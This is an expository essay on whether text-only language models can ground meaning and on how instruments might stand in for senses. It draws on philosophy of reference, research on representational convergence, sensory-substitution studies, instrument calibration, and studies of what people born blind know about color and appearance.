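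Even ordinary objects raise the problem. You might picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large packages. You would recognize these objects as stamps even if you had never considered that stamps could be like that. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The concept depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

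This is the conceptual role theory of meaning. The physics equation f = ma is another example. It relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them separately, and most people who use it can say little more about what any of them ultimately is.

On this theory, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it grasps a meaning. We can't tell from its training data. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model the right relations because human concepts produced the text, just as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. They also point to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never saw a zinc ion in training, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

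Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have everything people have. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus that can't pick out a coconut lacks only part of the concept. People who didn't yet know that water was H₂O also had an incomplete but meaningful concept of it. Researchers were divided over whether text-only models could understand language when the paper appeared. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that they could in some non-trivial sense.

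### Newman's problem

The main difficulty for any theory based on relations alone is that the same relations can fit many different worlds. Suppose all you can learn from a text in an unknown language is that A stands in some relation to B and to C, and that B stands in the same relation to C. The text could be about three people in order of height, or three wines in order of age.

More text would rule out some interpretations, but it would not solve a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation. The pairs cup–shoe, cup–moon and shoe–moon, for example, have exactly the structure in the text. So if you know only that some relation in the world has this structure, you know only that the world contains at least three things. A longer text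 would describe a more complicated structure, but any large enough collection of things would fit that too.

Chalmers's pure thinker has a partial answer. It has the concepts of cause and law, so it can suppose that A causes B, and arbitrary pairs of objects would not satisfy that supposition. But something more than structure must then explain how its concept of cause comes to be about causes.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept Newman's point. They think structure may be enough for logical words such as "and" and "or", which don't refer to objects. For other words, they think structure can contribute to meaning only in combination with a causal connection to the world and a suitable history.

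### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What two speakers agree they are talking about |
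| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding matters for whether a model's internal states are about anything. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, so they don't explain how any representation connects to the world. Linking "dog" to a mental image, for example, leaves open what makes it an image of a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

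To separate sensory data from reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. The model would have ample sensorimotor grounding, but it would never have interacted with the world. Like a text-only model, it would have only records of people's contact with the world.

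Their own account sets two conditions for reference. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Carrying information isn't enough for reference, because smoke can't misrepresent fire. The second condition is that evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. If one of these cells fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents what is there.

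They think a text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written, and text connects a model to uranium in the same way.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text. But developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters favor true answers. This training preserves internal states that help the model get facts right, and a false answer then counts as a failure because of how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, a model trained only on written sequences of moves in the board game Othello, appears to have developed an internal representation of the board.

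One weakness is that raters reward answers they believe, which aren't always true. If most raters shared a mistake, training would favor states that tracked the mistake. Training on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that runs, supports this account better because success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Harnad's later theory is closer to this one than the five-way division suggests, because both require a history of correction. They differ mainly on whether the correction must come from handling the things themselves or can come from people who know about them.

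On this account, a model can receive images and still fail the second condition. CLIP, an early model that learned to match pictures with captions, fails it because its training rewarded only correct pairings. Attaching a finished language model to a robot doesn't help either if the robot's successes and failures never change the model. In a 2026 commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that newer robot models are different, because their training selects internal states that lead to successful actions.

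If this account is right, a model has some content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Adams and Aizawa require such content of anything that thinks, so this would remove one obstacle to saying that a measuring program extends an AI agent's cognition. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is unclear whether the content would belong to the model, the agent's planning component, or the whole loop with its tools. They also warn that the content might be partly alien, because a model could track features of the world that match no human concept.

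### Do models of text and images converge?

Researchers can look for evidence of shared structure inside the models. A vision model turns each picture in a captioned set into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. The two kinds of list aren't directly comparable, but researchers can compare the distances within each set. A common test finds the ten pictures nearest to a given picture and the ten captions nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3.

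Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, the ways they measure distances between data points become more alike. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world.

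Their explanation starts from how often two events, a and b, occur together, compared with chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a) is the probability of a, and P(a, b) is the probability of both together. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 1%, so the ratio of 5% to 1% is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. If pictures and sentences each recorded every event perfectly, a model trained on either would learn the same value for every pair of events, and so the same structure.

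Ramidi and Scharp argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that shared structure could help solve the grounding problem. They review studies that matched representations from separately trained models. In one, a program matched images to ten category names without examples of correct pairs. It was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other results were much weaker. Two language models' representations had correlations of about 0.06 and 0.09 with the brain activity of people listening to stories.

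Ramidi and Scharp propose that words that occur together tend to refer to things that people experience together. Someone describing a hike, for example, will probably mention mountains and trails. The patterns in text therefore have the same causes in the world as the patterns in pictures. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that grounding requires only the right patterns, caused in the right way. Only the causal requirement lets this proposal avoid Newman's problem, which is that two structures can match perfectly without either being about anything.

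They also suggest that an octopus with a camera could learn what the islanders' words refer to by finding how its images correspond to their language. It might then be able to produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. This shows how text could make later sensory learning easier, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough, because the octopus needs the camera.

Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic interpretation. They note that "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, even though the two languages can't be converging on real dragons. They think the shared structure reflects how people experience the world, not how it fundamentally is. They also point out that cameras and microphones record what human senses can detect, and that similar training methods might themselves make the models' representations look alike.

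Later research supports some of this caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity between language models, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score can therefore come from the networks' shared design. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for similar misleading effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the overall layouts no longer became more alike as models grew, but the models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise found weaker agreement when it required distances to match as well as relations. The pattern may be reversed between language models, where *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across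 Large Language Models* (2026) found strong agreement on overall layout and less on close neighbors.

Some differences between text and images look hard to remove. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a vision model given a picture of a car found another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption found the same model of car in any pose. This difference remained with stronger language models and richer captions. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues found that no linear transformation (roughly, a combination of rotating and stretching) fully aligns existing vision and language representations. They expect this to hold at any scale because the cause is in the data.

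Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that it levels off, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), published in November, found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

The evidence supports a partly shared structure, but not the stronger idea that the type of data will eventually stop mattering. If a caption names a car but not its pose, even a larger model can't recover the pose from that caption. The evidence fits Chalmers's view better than either extreme, since he expects a mind without senses to know a great deal about how things are related but to miss some of what they are like.

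### Reference without understanding

A word can refer without its user understanding much. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a photocopy can be about Shakespeare though the copier understands nothing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say their argument doesn't show that models understand language. A reader of their commentary objected that a thermometer's readings match the temperature without the thermometer understanding it.

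The theories explain more together than separately. A causal chain could explain why a model's word "Peano" is about Peano, and conceptual role could explain how the model knows more about him than Luke does, such as what his axioms say and what follows from them. A causal chain alone doesn't provide that knowledge, since a copier has one too, and the symbols in an isolated system might be related to each other in the right ways without being about anything in particular.

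Whether a language model without senses can understand depends partly on what "understand" means. In a debate contribution, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguished behaving as if one understands from having the conscious experience of understanding. He thought that the models of the time might do the first but not the second, and that any further question about whether they "really" understand eventually becomes a question about words. Researchers can test whether a lack of senses limits the first kind of understanding by asking text-only models about things people perceive. These tests can't show whether a model has the conscious experience, because it could answer every question correctly without experiencing anything.

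## Whether an instrument can supply a missing sense

A camera or a thermometer might seem an obvious way to give a text-only model what it lacks. But there is an argument that a model without senses can't use instruments as people do:

1. A tool can extend only a capacity that its user already has.
2. A text-only model has no capacity to perceive the world.
3. Its instruments therefore can't extend its perception. They can only take the place of perception.

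If this is right, a biologist with a microscope and a text-only model with a measuring program are doing different kinds of things, even when they get the same number. The argument doesn't apply to the robot agent in OpenRUA, which could look at pictures and so had some perception to extend.

The first premise fits a common view of technology. Brey (2000) discusses the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that every technology extends the human body or nervous system to increase its power or speed. On that view, a tool can only increase a capacity its user already has. But some tools provide new abilities. An aircraft, for example, neither strengthens nor replaces human flight, because people can't fly without one. An instrument might likewise give a model an ability it never had.

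The second premise depends on what perceiving requires. On the broadest of Chalmers's definitions, a model that receives text already perceives. A defender of the argument can reply that the model perceives only the text, not what it is about. That reply seems fair for an essay, but less clearly so for a reading that a thermometer produced a second ago.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to perception. The extended cognition thesis is about thinking in general, so a program that measures a nut could still extend a text-only model's reasoning about where to move the gripper.

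The closest human test of the first premise comes from people blind from birth who used a device to get information that normally comes through the eyes.

### Seeing with the skin

In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a machine that turned camera pictures into touch, a technique called sensory substitution. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes how it worked. The user sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, arranged in a square about 25 cm across. A television camera stood on a tripod, and each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. A white circle in front of the camera produced a round patch of buzzing on the user's back.

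The team tested 25 people blind from birth, 5 who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. Seven of those blind from birth practiced for over 40 hours each and learned to identify about 25 things, such as a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. Identifying a new object could take 15 minutes, but often took less than 10 seconds by the fifth time. The users could also describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another.

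One of the blind users was a psychologist who had taught students for years that things look bigger as they get closer. He first experienced this in the chair, when someone moved an object towards the camera. Some users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image on their backs.

Performance was still well below ordinary sight. Six blind users asked which way a checkerboard tilted were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average. Sighted people who looked at a similarly coarse display were right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds. White and colleagues attributed most of the system's limits to the crude display, not the skin. Bach-y-Rita, in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, reports that blind users could catch a ball rolling across a table, and concludes that we see with the brain, not the eyes.

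These results count against the first premise as stated. People who had never seen had no sight to extend, yet they could use the device to learn the shapes and positions of things beyond their reach. But they did have touch and a lifetime of handling objects. The results are therefore consistent with a weaker premise, that an instrument can help someone perceive the world only if they already have some sense. A text-only model would still not meet that condition.

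### Why it mattered who moved the camera

Users did much better when they could turn the camera themselves. In one test, they had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and corrections after mistakes, they reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they reached 100% within 54 trials.

Their reports also changed when they moved the camera, from feelings on their backs to objects in front of them. Psychologists call this change distal attribution. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a sensation to a stable outside world when, and only when, it changes in step with their own movements of the sensor.

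The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë went further. They argued that users had to move the camera to learn how their sensations would change with their actions, and that this practical knowledge made the experience like seeing. In *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, Briscoe (2015) explains the same finding differently. The brain has to work out the most likely cause of the buzzing, and a feeling on the back is normally caused by something touching it. Turning a camera doesn't usually change what touches the user's back, so that explanation becomes unlikely when the buzzing changes with the camera. The user also needs to know where the camera is pointing to work out where an object is. Moving the camera provides that information, but in principle it could come from another source.

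Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, tried to separate control from information. They tested 35 pairs of people who each held a device that vibrated according to the distance of nearby objects. Both devices sat on a single sliding bar. One person moved the bar and the other let their hand ride along, so both got the same vibrations and nearly the same movement. Each had to say which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm across, was wider. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that the person moving the bar did better. This favors Briscoe, but only weakly, because several participants said they used strategies that didn't involve perceiving anything in space.

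Control isn't always enough either. In *There is something out there*, Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005) put headphones fitted with a camera on 60 blindfolded students, who didn't know the camera was there. Software turned its picture into sound. After about 20 minutes of moving around, the students rated seven explanations of the sounds from 0 to 10. Students whose movements affected the sounds gave an average of 5.3 to explanations that involved such a link, while the others gave them 1.4. But the true explanation, that a camera was filming a glowing object, never got the highest rating. The highest score, 6.4, went to the idea that sensors turned the positions of the student's head and hand directly into sound. They had noticed that they were affecting the sounds without concluding that the sounds came from an object. The users of the vibrating chair knew they were using a camera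 and had far more practice, and both probably helped.

If Briscoe is right, an AI agent can place an object in the world once it knows where its camera is, which a robot's software can supply as a few numbers. If Hurley and Noë are right, the agent would need skills it had built up by moving and sensing. The agent in OpenRUA had the numbers and wrote programs that used sensor readings to adjust a movement, but it didn't carry any skill from one job to the next.

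### Perceiving or reading?

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, compare sensory substitution to reading and think that researchers were wrong to treat it as a kind of perception. A child who learns to read already understands spoken words, and letters provide a second route to the same meanings. They argue that a substitution device likewise gives its user a second route to things the user already knows through another sense.

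Their main example is the vOICe, a device that turns pictures into sound. It scans the scene from left to right, with higher pitches for higher positions and louder sounds for brighter areas. A rising pitch doesn't naturally suggest a diagonal line, so the user has to learn the code. A user who recognizes a right angle this way relies on already knowing what one is.

Several findings fit this comparison. Users identify new objects faster if the objects belong to categories they trained on, which suggests that they use what they know about those categories. Nobody had shown that users could track several objects at once, as sighted people do. Using the devices also takes more effort than ordinary perception. In another study, researchers magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of blind people trained on a device that delivers pictures to the tongue. Some felt tingling on the tongue, and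 none reported seeing anything. Deroy and Auvray conclude that better technology won't close the gap with sight, because the limits come partly from having to learn a code.

The comparison with reading is less convincing for touch. A square feels square on the back, so there is less of a code to learn, and Deroy and Auvray accept that reading is a closer match for devices like the vOICe. A simpler task also provides some evidence of perception. People wore a light sensor on one finger and a motor on their back that buzzed when they pointed at a lamp, and they learned to judge how far away the lamp was by sweeping an arm back and forth. Siegle (2007) found that people who experienced the light as a solid object judged distance better than those who didn't, and took this as a sign that they were perceiving the light and not just inferring where it was. But people who were good at the task may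 have come to experience it differently because they were good at it.

If Deroy and Auvray are right, the argument for a difference in kind is stronger in one way, because a second route depends on a first, and a text-only model has never handled a cup or heard a voice. But their view also weakens the objection that the model is "only reading". For people, reading a scene is slow and limited compared with looking at it. A text-only model has no faster way to take anything in, so its reading isn't a poor substitute for something better.

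### Detecting what no sense can

The blind users' camera picked up light, which most people can see, whereas a radio telescope picks up radio waves, which no human can sense. In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) distinguishes several ways instruments widen what people can find out.

- **Extrapolation** strengthens a sense that people already have. An ordinary telescope does this for sight.
- **Conversion** takes something that one sense could detect and presents it to another. A screen that displays sound as a moving line is an example, and so is the vibrating chair.
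- **Augmentation** gives access to properties that people can't detect at all, such as the magnetism of an atom.

It can be hard to tell whether an instrument extends a sense or supplies a missing one. One could say that a radio telescope extends sight to longer wavelengths, since radio waves and visible light are both electromagnetic radiation. But the eye doesn't detect the radio waves; the astronomer only looks at a picture that a computer has drawn from them.

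Only extrapolation requires the user to already have the same capacity. If the first premise were true in general, radio astronomers wouldn't be extending human perception, since nobody has a radio sense. If they are replacing perception instead, the argument no longer separates people from AI systems, because human scientists use many instruments that would count as replacing it.

Seeing the final picture may matter little to understanding a telescope's measurements, though a defender could argue that astronomers still need eyes for that step. Suppose that a blind astronomer reads the measurements as a table of numbers in Braille. The dots feel nothing like a galaxy, and hearing the numbers read aloud would work just as well. If the astronomer understands the measurements, that understanding comes from what they know about galaxies and telescopes, not from the sense used to read the numbers.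 The use of an instrument doesn't show whether a model could have that knowledge without ever having sensed anything.

### Do we see through a microscope?

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about people. Bas van Fraassen accepts that instruments can detect things, but denies that this counts as observing them. Hacking's *Microscopes* sets out van Fraassen's reasoning. If you see a fir tree through a window, you can open the window and look at it directly, and you can walk up to many of the things you see through binoculars. But you can never see a blood platelet with the naked eye, so van Fraassen concludes that we don't see through a microscope. He thinks we can use a scientific theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes. Looking back on learning physics, he says he could have remained agnostic even about the existence of light.

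Ian Hacking disagrees and gives two arguments based on how people use microscopes. First, microscopes that work on quite different physical principles show the same small dense bodies in a blood platelet, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Second, technicians mark positions on a slide with tiny metal grids. Someone draws a grid with labeled squares at an ordinary size, and a machine shrinks it until it is too small to see. The microscope shows the same grid with the same labels, and we know this image is accurate because we made the grid.

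Van Fraassen replied to Hacking that we can always accept that a microscope is useful without believing that it shows us something real. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, a later paper on the dispute, calls this reply formally correct but unsatisfying. The reply gives no reason for treating the naked eye as special.

Van Fraassen's standard has an odd result for a text-only model. If the model trusted only what it could observe without instruments, it would have to remain agnostic about tables and chairs. Van Fraassen could answer that "observable" means observable by humans, and that a model can rely on what people have seen, but then people would be observing for it. Hacking's tests avoid this problem because neither requires the user to have seen the thing directly. An agent could compare two instruments that work differently, or have a machine cut a part to a known size and then measure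 the part. The agent in OpenRUA sometimes compared two cameras, but this is a weaker test than Hacking's because both cameras worked the same way.

### Calibrating an instrument that no sense can check

Someone has to make sure that an instrument's readings are right, and for a radio telescope nobody can do this by looking at the sky. Instead, engineers show the receiver two sources of known strength. They often express the strength of a radio signal as the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. The receiver adds noise of its own, so its output follows:

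output = gain × (temperature of the source + receiver noise)

Suppose a radio telescope's receiver gives an output of 3.40 when it views an absorber at room temperature, 290 kelvin, and 1.27 when it views one cooled with liquid nitrogen to 77 kelvin. The output differs by 2.13 over 213 kelvin, so the gain is 0.01 per kelvin. An output of 3.40 therefore corresponds to 340 kelvin, of which the absorber accounts for 290 and the receiver adds 50. If the telescope then points at the sky and the output is 0.60, the total is 60 kelvin, and the sky accounts for 10 of them.

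This requires measuring the absorbers with a thermometer, which raises the same problem. People can feel that hot water is hotter than cold water, but not that 50 degrees is halfway between freezing and boiling. The obvious method is to mark where the thermometer's liquid stands at freezing and boiling and divide the space between into 100 equal steps, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way agree at 0 and at 100, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44, and nobody can feel which is right.

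In the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by building several of each type and checking whether they agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed how much air they contained, so he preferred those. Disagreement showed that at least one thermometer was wrong, but thermometers that agreed could still have shared the same error.

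Calibrating a thermometer may not have to start with the senses, although historically it did, because someone had to watch water freeze and boil. If you heat water steadily, its temperature stops rising when it boils, so even an unmarked thermometer would show a pause. A system with a heater and such a thermometer could find the boiling point without seeing any bubbles. Calibration seems to require independent instruments, some control over what they measure, and a theory about how they work.

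### Do models see through instruments or read them?

The philosopher Don Ihde distinguishes tools people perceive through, such as a telescope or a blind person's stick, from tools they read, such as a thermometer or compass, according to IEET's *(Post)Human-Technology Relations*.

An AI agent seems to read its measuring program, since the program's output is usually text. But a multimodal model can also receive an instrument's output as a picture. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that text works better than pictures.

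The researchers used six kinds of question from BLINK, a test of visual perception. The models had to judge which of several points was nearest, tell how a camera had moved between two pictures, match points between two views of a scene, match corresponding parts of two related objects, choose the missing piece of a picture, and locate objects. For each kind, the researchers ran a suitable vision tool, such as one that estimates the depth of every pixel. They then compared how the models did with the original pictures alone, with the tool's output added as another image, and with that output added as short text instead. They call the text a Perception Program, although it is a structured summary and not code that the model runs.

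To summarize a depth map, their method divides it into a grid. For each square, it lists the position and the nearest and farthest values. It also compares the average nearness, μ, of neighboring squares and writes "a in front of b" if:

μ(a) > μ(b) + τ

The margin τ stops it from reporting tiny differences. For a map of movement between two pictures, it writes only "left" or "right" for each square.

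The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the questions about depth and about camera movement.

| Model | Depth: pictures alone | Depth: map as image | Depth: map as text | Movement: pictures alone | Movement: map as image | Movement: map as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 52.4 | 65.1 | 81.5 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8 | 61.8 | 77.7 | 48.1 | 33.8 | 63.9 |
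| Qwen3VL-4B | 47.0 | 42.4 | 61.0 | 45.9 | 67.7 | 94.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 40.6 | 37.9 | 69.9 | 45.9 | 75.2 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 29.6 | 25.0 | 32.3 | 49.6 | 56.4 | 69.2 |

Every model did better with text than with the image on both kinds of question. The image sometimes made a model do worse than it did with no tool, as with Gemini on questions about movement. Across all six kinds of question, GPT-5 Mini averaged about 60% with the pictures alone, 61% with the tool's image and 85% with the text. Text did better than the image in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and the exception was the smallest model, which did slightly better with the image at matching points between two views.

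Janjua and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 Mini, which could use a good text summary of a depth map, could write one itself by looking at the map. On a three-by-three grid, it put the squares in roughly the right order from near to far. As the grids got finer, its order soon bore almost no relation to the real one.

The comparison involves more than pictures and words, however, because the models given text also got the coordinates of the labeled points in the question, which makes it much easier to look up the right square. Much of the perceiving had also been done before the models got the text. If most squares are marked "left", a model has little more to work out about how the camera moved. For the missing piece, the text included a score for how well each candidate's edges matched the picture, so a model could simply pick the higher scores. The gains therefore show how much a good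 summary helps, but they also depend partly on the people who decided what to put in it. An agent that writes its own measuring program has to make those decisions itself.

Even so, the experiment suggests that these models use text summaries of an instrument's output better than they interpret the raw output, such as a depth map. The five models date from 2025, and the stronger models of late 2026 may be better at interpreting raw output. All five could also see the original pictures, so the scores don't show how well a text-only model would do with the summaries alone.

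Reading a summary also has a drawback, because the summary passes on the tool's mistakes and the method has no step for correcting them. Janjua and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini often checked the text against other evidence before they answered. A text-only model can't look back at the picture, so it would need a second instrument to check the first, much as Regnault did.

### Instruments as senses for AI scientists

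Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, propose treating laboratory instruments as "artificial scientific senses" for AI. They argue that AI can't make discoveries on its own if it works only from data that people have already collected and cleaned. They want an AI scientist to receive the raw signals from microscopes, spectrometers and other equipment. The system would also track the state of the experiment, such as whether a machine was working properly.

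In their proposal, the system perceives actively and doesn't just receive data. If a reading looked wrong, it would zoom in, measure again, recalibrate the instrument or switch to another one. This is close to what the users in White and colleagues' study did with the camera, and it means the system would do more than read finished reports.

Zhuang and colleagues are clear that the signals need interpretation. One of their examples is a technique that separates the substances in a sample, weighs their molecules and displays the results as a series of peaks. A peak may disappear because a substance is gone or because something else in the sample interfered with the measurement. A chemist works out which by considering when the substance came out of the machine, what fragments it broke into and how the experiment was set up. The paper proposes new kinds of model that take in such data directly,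 along with software tools for analysis. It doesn't report an experiment showing that such a system perceives better than one that reads processed results.

For this kind of work, the argument for a difference in kind is weak. A chemist can't sense the weight of a molecule any more than a language model can, and both have to interpret the peaks. The chemist's ordinary senses matter more when something happens that nobody planned to measure. A chemist may smell burning or hear a pump start to rattle. An AI scientist would notice only if someone had connected a suitable sensor, or if the system had realized it needed one.

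## What can be learned about the sensed world from text alone

If a measuring program reports a curved yellow object 18 cm long, a text-only model might conclude that the object is a banana, but only if the model has learned from text what bananas look like. People born blind or deaf are in a partly similar position, because they learn much of what they know about colors or sounds from language.

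### What people born blind know about color and animals

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colors belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Adults born blind know that red and orange are similar to each other and different from blue and green. These findings conflict with the philosopher John Locke's claim that no amount of explanation would enable a blind person to understand light and color. Locke thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture.

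Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested more detailed knowledge. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and had them sort the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by color. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups' results was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for color, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation.

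Color was also the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants labeled their color piles in one or two words, such as "white" or "black and white", and mostly agreed on the labels. Their labels for shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about color and least about shape.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said they have skin. More blind than sighted participants (55% to 20%) thought that sharks have scales. Here the inference was correct, since sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted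 participants picked the parrot, while most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

It is hard to infer an animal's color from its kind, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The researchers acknowledge that Locke's view might still explain part of the result. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect "white" to a remembered color, but a blind person can connect it only to other words, which may make the fact harder to learn.

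*Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color when they sorted the foods into groups.

Blind people can disagree with sighted people without understanding less. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people agreed least about which birds are similar. But sighted people in industrialized societies tend to judge animals by their looks, while experts rely more on behavior and ecology. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found the largest differences for animals. Its blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, but the two groups shared a great deal of knowledge.

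### Guessing a color from a purpose

Blind people may know the principles behind objects' colors better than the colors themselves. According to the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), people born blind understand, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. They also know that two stop signs are more likely to be the same color than two cars. Yet in one study, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all of the sighted participants did.

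Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested whether people can infer how colorful an object is from what it is for. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colors helps one object serve its purpose, for example by attracting children or marking different flavors.

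Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the objects that benefit from color. One blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that colors grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned the books at home. The table shows how closely the estimates agreed, first across all the objects and then on the difference in colorfulness within each pair.

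| Estimates compared | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The correlation of 0.23 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 therefore agreed with blind people on differences within pairs, but not clearly with sighted people, as one might expect if blind people and GPT-4 both learned from language. With 30 pairs and one model, though, this is weak evidence.

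GPT-4's explanations don't reveal how it arrived at its numbers. In its explanation for the manual, it wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although Hauptman and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 as a model trained only on text.

A model can also rely on memory far more than a person can. GPT-4 correctly gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, a kind of salamander, but text about either animal may well mention its color. Smaller models sometimes give green as the color of a banana, a mistake blind people apparently don't make. The models do so because people are more likely to mention a banana's color when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues take this finding from *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), which studied associations such as red with hot and blue with cold. Many people born blind share those associations.

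### The same answers from different parts of the brain

When sighted people recall that roses are red, they use some of the same brain areas they use to see color, as *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* explains. These areas also encode how similar colors are. In blind people, areas related to language encode this similarity instead, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on the body's role in thought.

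In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of people born blind as they processed words for things they could not perceive (such as "red" and "rainbow"), words for things they could perceive (such as "rain" and "cup"), and abstract words (such as "justice"). Activity in the anterior temporal lobe, on the side of the brain near the front, varied with whether the participants could perceive what a word stood for.

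So people can give the same answers about color while their brains represent it differently. A model's correct answers therefore don't prove that it represents color as sighted people do, but it could represent color differently and still know about it. Even for sighted people, sight alone may not be enough to know about objects, since the study of object knowledge found that such knowledge in the visual cortex depends on a connection with the brain's language system.

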